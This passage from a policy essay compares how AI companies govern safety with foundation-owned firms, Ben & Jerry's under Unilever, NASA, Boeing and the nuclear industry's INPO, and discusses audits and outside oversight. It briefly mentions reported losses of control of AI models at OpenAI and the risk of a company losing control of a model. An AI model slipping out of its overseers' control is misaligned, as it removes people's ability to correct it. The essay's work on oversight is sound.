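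This is a good reason to act early, but not an argument against enforcement. The two sides are closer than the debate suggests. In his November essay, Amodei asks for laws on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of AI development. According to thezvi, he also opposes a broad federal law that would override the states' rules.

Anthropic's fight with the Department of Defense is the best reply to Toner and McCauley. The government demanded that the company drop its limits, and its chief executive refused. A regulator with more power over AI companies could have made that refusal harder. Outside enforcement also depends on individuals, and voters can't be sure that the officials in charge will care more about safety than chief executives do.

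The reply is strongest against giving one government department wide discretion. It is weaker against narrower rules that protect auditors' access and right to publish, because those rules would limit the companies without giving officials a say in what the models do. METR can currently publish its findings about Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. If a future chief executive ended the arrangement, METR would need a law to keep its access to the company.

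## What do other companies and industries show?

Most AI companies' safety promises are less than ten years old, too recent to show what makes such promises last after the people who made them leave. Some European companies have belonged to charitable foundations for more than a century, and investigators have spent decades studying accidents in spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power. None of these cases closely matches AI, but they are useful for testing particular claims about structure and culture.

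### Companies that belong to foundations

The brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science, and it has controlled his brewery since the 1880s. Denmark has many companies controlled by foundations. At the drug maker Novo Nordisk, a foundation holds a little over a quarter of the shares but about three-quarters of the votes.

Steen Thomsen and three co-authors found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that Danish foundations kept their companies for longer than other owners did, and that foundation-owned companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Supporters of foundation ownership often say such companies are six times as likely as others to last 40 years, but that figure probably overstates the effect of the ownership, because founders usually give a foundation a company that has already succeeded. A fairer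 comparison would match companies by age, size and industry at the time of the gift.

Henry Hansmann and Thomsen got around part of this problem by comparing 113 foundation-owned Danish companies with one another, using data from 2003 to 2008. They found better financial performance where the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's managers. This counts against OpenAI's arrangement, in which most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and in favour of Anthropic's trust. But the study didn't measure loyalty to a mission.

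Foundation-owned companies seldom have to choose between profit and their owner's mission. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) points out that the Novo Nordisk Foundation exists to give the company a stable owner and to fund research, hospitals and humanitarian work, most of which depends on the company's profits. Similarly, the trust that controls the American chocolate maker Hershey uses its income to run a school. These companies' long histories therefore show that a foundation or trust can keep legal control for generations, but not that it would give up large profits for a principle.

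They also show that a guardian can remove a company's leaders without having to reverse the decision. In October 2025 the chair of Novo Nordisk and six other directors agreed to leave after a dispute with the foundation, which wanted faster change as the company lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly. The foundation's own chair, a former chief executive of the company, took over the board. Unlike at OpenAI in 2023, the staff did not threaten to quit, and no rival offered to hire them all. The foundation wanted better business results, so employees had less to fear from it than OpenAI's staff did from their board. It also had a credible successor who wanted the job.

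The need for capital has weakened some foundations' ownership of their companies. Carlsberg's foundation once had to own a majority of the brewery's shares. In 2007 it loosened this rule so that the brewery could raise money for a takeover, and it kept control through shares with extra votes. OpenAI and Anthropic also separate voting control from share ownership, but they need far more money. A mature brewery can fund most of its growth from profits, whereas an AI company has to keep raising money from outside investors, who can ask each time for changes to the powers of the foundation or trust that oversees it.

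Guardians can also give up control voluntarily. Hershey's trustees tried to sell the company in 2002 but backed down after the town protested and Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court. OpenAI's nonprofit nearly gave up control in 2024, and attorneys general intervened. In both cases the structure survived partly because state officials had the authority to defend it.

### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

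Ben & Jerry's is a closer match for the AI companies because its social mission could conflict with its owner's profits. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream maker in 1978 and became known for supporting progressive causes. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. To close the deal, Unilever accepted an eleven-member board with nine independent directors who chose their own colleagues and successors.

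In an unusual division of power, the agreement gave the independent directors primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. They could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with it. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom all employees answered.

The two sides kept their disputes private for about two decades. The directors supported causes such as action on climate change. They say their objections stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. They more than once considered suing Unilever.

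In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who had sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. Its directors objected to sales in the occupied Palestinian territories, but Zinger could hardly stop selling only there, because Israeli law bars companies from discriminating by location. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence to the announcement saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors told NBC that this was not their position.

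At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion within a very short period, according to Fried and Reiter, and by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, according to Gioino. Neither figure isolates the effect of the boycott, because Unilever also published disappointing results around that time. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, but by then he had also failed in a takeover bid and an activist investor had joined his board.

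In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by transferring the Israeli business to him. He can now sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely, without needing a licence.

Ben & Jerry's independent directors sued over the transfer and settled, then sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking their donations and public statements about Gaza. An arbitrator had already ruled that Unilever reasonably refused one set of donations. In 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation and moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. A new nine-year term limit then disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the parent company's two appointees on the board.

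Ben & Jerry's Foundation joined the directors' lawsuit after Magnum stopped its funding, although Magnum says it will keep funding the foundation (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed major portions of the case (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026), but several claims about corporate control can proceed (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). Days after the ruling, the company named three new independent directors. Cohen calls their appointment improper, while the company says it follows the merger agreement. Cohen and Greenfield are exploring a plan to put the brand under employee ownership, but Magnum says the brand is not for sale (Mint, *Ben & Jerry's founders explore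 deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*).

### Too much power, or too little?

People usually worry that mission guardians will give in to investors, founders and staff who own shares. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much, because they answer to nobody and gain nothing personally when the mission succeeds. Fried and Reiter call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", the danger that guardians may harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they wanted. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end the company's sales in the occupied Palestinian territories and instead made them permanent.

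Fried and Reiter know of only three companies whose guardians can override investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit. They count two of the three, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI in 2023, as failures. They expect few companies to choose such guardians in future without a way to remove them. They also doubt that guardians at one or two AI companies would help society much, since rivals without guardians would do whatever those companies refused to do. Anthropic gave a similar reason for withdrawing its pledge to pause.

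Two failures out of three is a high rate, but the sample is very small. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

A law review article, *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), argues instead that the two-tier structure exposes a social mission to an unchecked parent company with other motives. On this view, the directors lost because they had too little power. They could object to a licence but could not stop Unilever from handing over the whole Israeli business. Fried and Reiter's description of the contract supports this, since any power the agreement did not expressly give the board belonged to Unilever. If the directors had controlled the trademark outright, Zinger's licence would presumably have expired at the end of 2022, as they had announced.

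How well the board did also depends on how broadly one defines the mission. Fried and Reiter judge the directors mainly by one decision, which they think fell outside the company's historical mission. They acknowledge that the directors may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. Over 25 years, the board may also have saved a factory and protected many campaigns that Unilever would rather have avoided.

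Ben & Jerry's behaviour now that its old directors have gone is a partial test of whether the brand needed them to keep campaigning. In Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026), a company spokesperson lists recent stands on immigration enforcement, refugees and voting rights. Cohen says the brand has shied away from criticising the Trump administration. If the campaigning continues for several more years, customers and staff were probably sustaining much of it. A gradual retreat to uncontroversial causes would suggest that the board mattered.

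Both readings fit the timing. The arrangement lasted while it cost Unilever little and broke within a year of becoming expensive, so it is better evidence for the limits of structure than for its strength. It also shows how an owner can get around a veto without formally abolishing it. Unilever moved the disputed business elsewhere, stopped the funding, and put the brand under a new parent that changed the rules on who could serve on the board.

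OpenAI's Foundation is better protected than the Ben & Jerry's board, because state officials can help defend its powers, while that board's directors had to go to court by themselves. But OpenAI's management could bypass the Foundation's safety committee too, by treating a safety question as a commercial one.

### NASA and Boeing

The best evidence about culture comes from accident investigations that examined organisations from the inside. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 because a rubber seal failed in cold weather. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose account Kroll and colleagues draw on, described a "normalization of deviance" at NASA. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable.

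On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights, so managers treated it as a repair problem, and they turned down engineers' requests to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. It found that practices from the time of Challenger had returned, including schedule pressure and a "silent safety program".

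NASA had created a new safety office at headquarters after Challenger, but the investigators found that safety staff working on the shuttle still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. They recommended an independent technical authority with its own budget and no responsibility for schedule or cost. The inquiry is best known for blaming culture, but this recommendation was structural, much like the protected fund that Caputo suggested for AI companies' safety teams.

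NASA's safety culture decayed even though the agency had no shareholders and many of its employees cared deeply about the astronauts' safety, so a profit motive isn't necessary for such decay. The shuttle flew 87 successful missions between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, and that success contributed to the decay. AI companies face the same risk whenever a release passes without a disaster. They have many small incidents to learn from, such as the more than 80 losses of control that California says OpenAI admitted to, but NASA also had many warnings from loose foam.

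Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Kroll and colleagues report that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety, although the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about.

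Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing, and a panel of 24 experts reported in February 2024 after more than 250 interviews and several staff surveys. The panel found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture, and found that employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation. These included employees who approve designs on the government's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. Boeing had reorganised after the crashes to protect them from interference. The panel thought this had helped, but found that managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs.

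The panel published its findings on Boeing almost five years after the second 737 MAX crash and seven weeks after a door plug blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. By then Boeing had replaced its chief executive and publicly committed to reform. This is evidence that new leadership does not repair a culture quickly, and that employees judge whether it is safe to speak up partly by who sets their pay. The same concern applies to safety staff at AI companies, who depend on their managers for pay and share grants.

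### Do safer cultures have fewer accidents?

Disaster reports can't show how many organisations with equally bad habits never had a disaster, but studies of ordinary workplaces can help. Psychologists ask workers about safety climate, meaning their shared impression of how much priority safety really gets, and compare the answers with accident records.

*Workplace Safety* (Christian et al., 2009) pooled dozens of these studies. The correlation between a work group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries was roughly −0.4, the strongest association with accidents among the factors examined. Climate accounted for about 16% of the variation in accidents between groups. When researchers used individuals' own impressions instead, the correlation was only about −0.15, or around 2% of the variation. This suggests that the shared norm matters more than one conscientious employee's opinion,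 although averaging answers across a group also removes some random error, which makes the correlation look stronger.

Part of the link between safety climate and injuries runs from injuries to climate. Beus and colleagues (2010) compared studies that measured climate before injuries with studies that measured it afterwards, and found that injuries predicted later climate better than climate predicted later injuries. This is probably because people who have seen a colleague hurt think less of their employer's safety. The same analysis found that, of the parts of climate, workers' impression of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries most reliably. Leaders' beliefs therefore seem to matter partly through what staff notice about them.

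These studies mostly count falls, cuts and similar injuries, which are common enough to compare. Rare disasters may have different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and an independent panel later found that BP had mistaken declining injury rates for proof that its plants were safe. An AI company could make the same mistake by treating a drop in harmful chatbot answers as evidence that it is less likely to lose control of a model.

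### Inspectors from other plants

When David Robinson left OpenAI, he urged AI companies to learn from nuclear engineering's layers of protection. The American nuclear industry also has an organisation for keeping up safe habits between accidents, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Nuclear utilities created it in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March. Its teams, which include experienced staff on loan from other plants, visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and grade the plant. INPO keeps the reports confidential but shares the grades with the chief executives of its member companies.

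Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why nuclear utilities accept oversight by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so each company has a reason to care how the others behave. INPO cannot close a plant, but the industry's mutual insurer considers its grades when setting premiums, and the federal regulator can shut a reactor down.

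The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the regulator's backing matters. INPO criticised the plant's management for years, but this peer pressure had little effect. In 1987 the regulator learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and closed the plant, which was very expensive for its owner. INPO then took its criticism of the senior managers to the owner's board, and the following year the company's president resigned and its chairman retired early.

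Around 1980 a typical American reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and the rate later fell below one. INPO gets much of the credit, but the regulator also tightened its rules, and utilities earn more when reactors run without interruption. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare. Despite years of visits, both INPO and the regulator also missed a serious fault at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

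The nuclear industry's record supports an explanation that combines governance structures and safety culture better than it supports either alone. Inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) teach and check habits that no rulebook could fully describe, while the insurer and regulator give managers a reason to listen. AI companies lack several of the conditions that helped INPO.

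| Condition | American nuclear plants in INPO's early decades | Leading AI companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Most utilities served separate regions and could share lessons | Companies compete for the same customers and researchers |
| Shared consequences | An accident at one plant threatened every plant | Unclear; California sued only OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack |
| Leverage | Insurance premiums and a regulator able to close plants | Companies admit assessors voluntarily, and no assessor can stop a release |
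| Small failures | Plants reported them and INPO circulated the lessons | Outsiders mostly learn of them when a company chooses to disclose |
| Pace of change | The same reactor runs for decades | A new model can replace the old one within months |

After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, a presidential commission recommended that the oil industry create an institute like INPO and warned that it had to be independent of the industry's lobbyists. The companies instead set up a Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute, their main lobby group. An AI version could easily go the same way if AI companies designed it alone.

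Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose ways to supply the missing leverage. Governments could require audits before buying AI systems, and insurers would state clearly whether they cover AI risks. A separate body would oversee the auditors under government-approved standards and could revoke their accreditation. The paper sets out four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest. The highest level, at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, is not yet feasible. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so they stand to benefit from the proposal, but they also want rules against auditors depending on the companies that pay them.

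Their proposal also differs from the nuclear model in areas where AI changes faster. A visit every two years would be useless for a model that a company changes every few weeks, so they want automated monitoring, and reviews whenever a company releases a model or has a serious incident. They would still examine governance and safety culture periodically, since those change more slowly.

INPO's practice of borrowing inspectors from other nuclear plants would be the hardest part of its system for AI companies to copy. The inspectors know the work and take new ideas back to their own plants, but an Anthropic engineer inspecting OpenAI would see designs that Anthropic could use. Independent groups such as METR avoid that conflict, though they have to compete for scarce researchers with companies that can offer shares.
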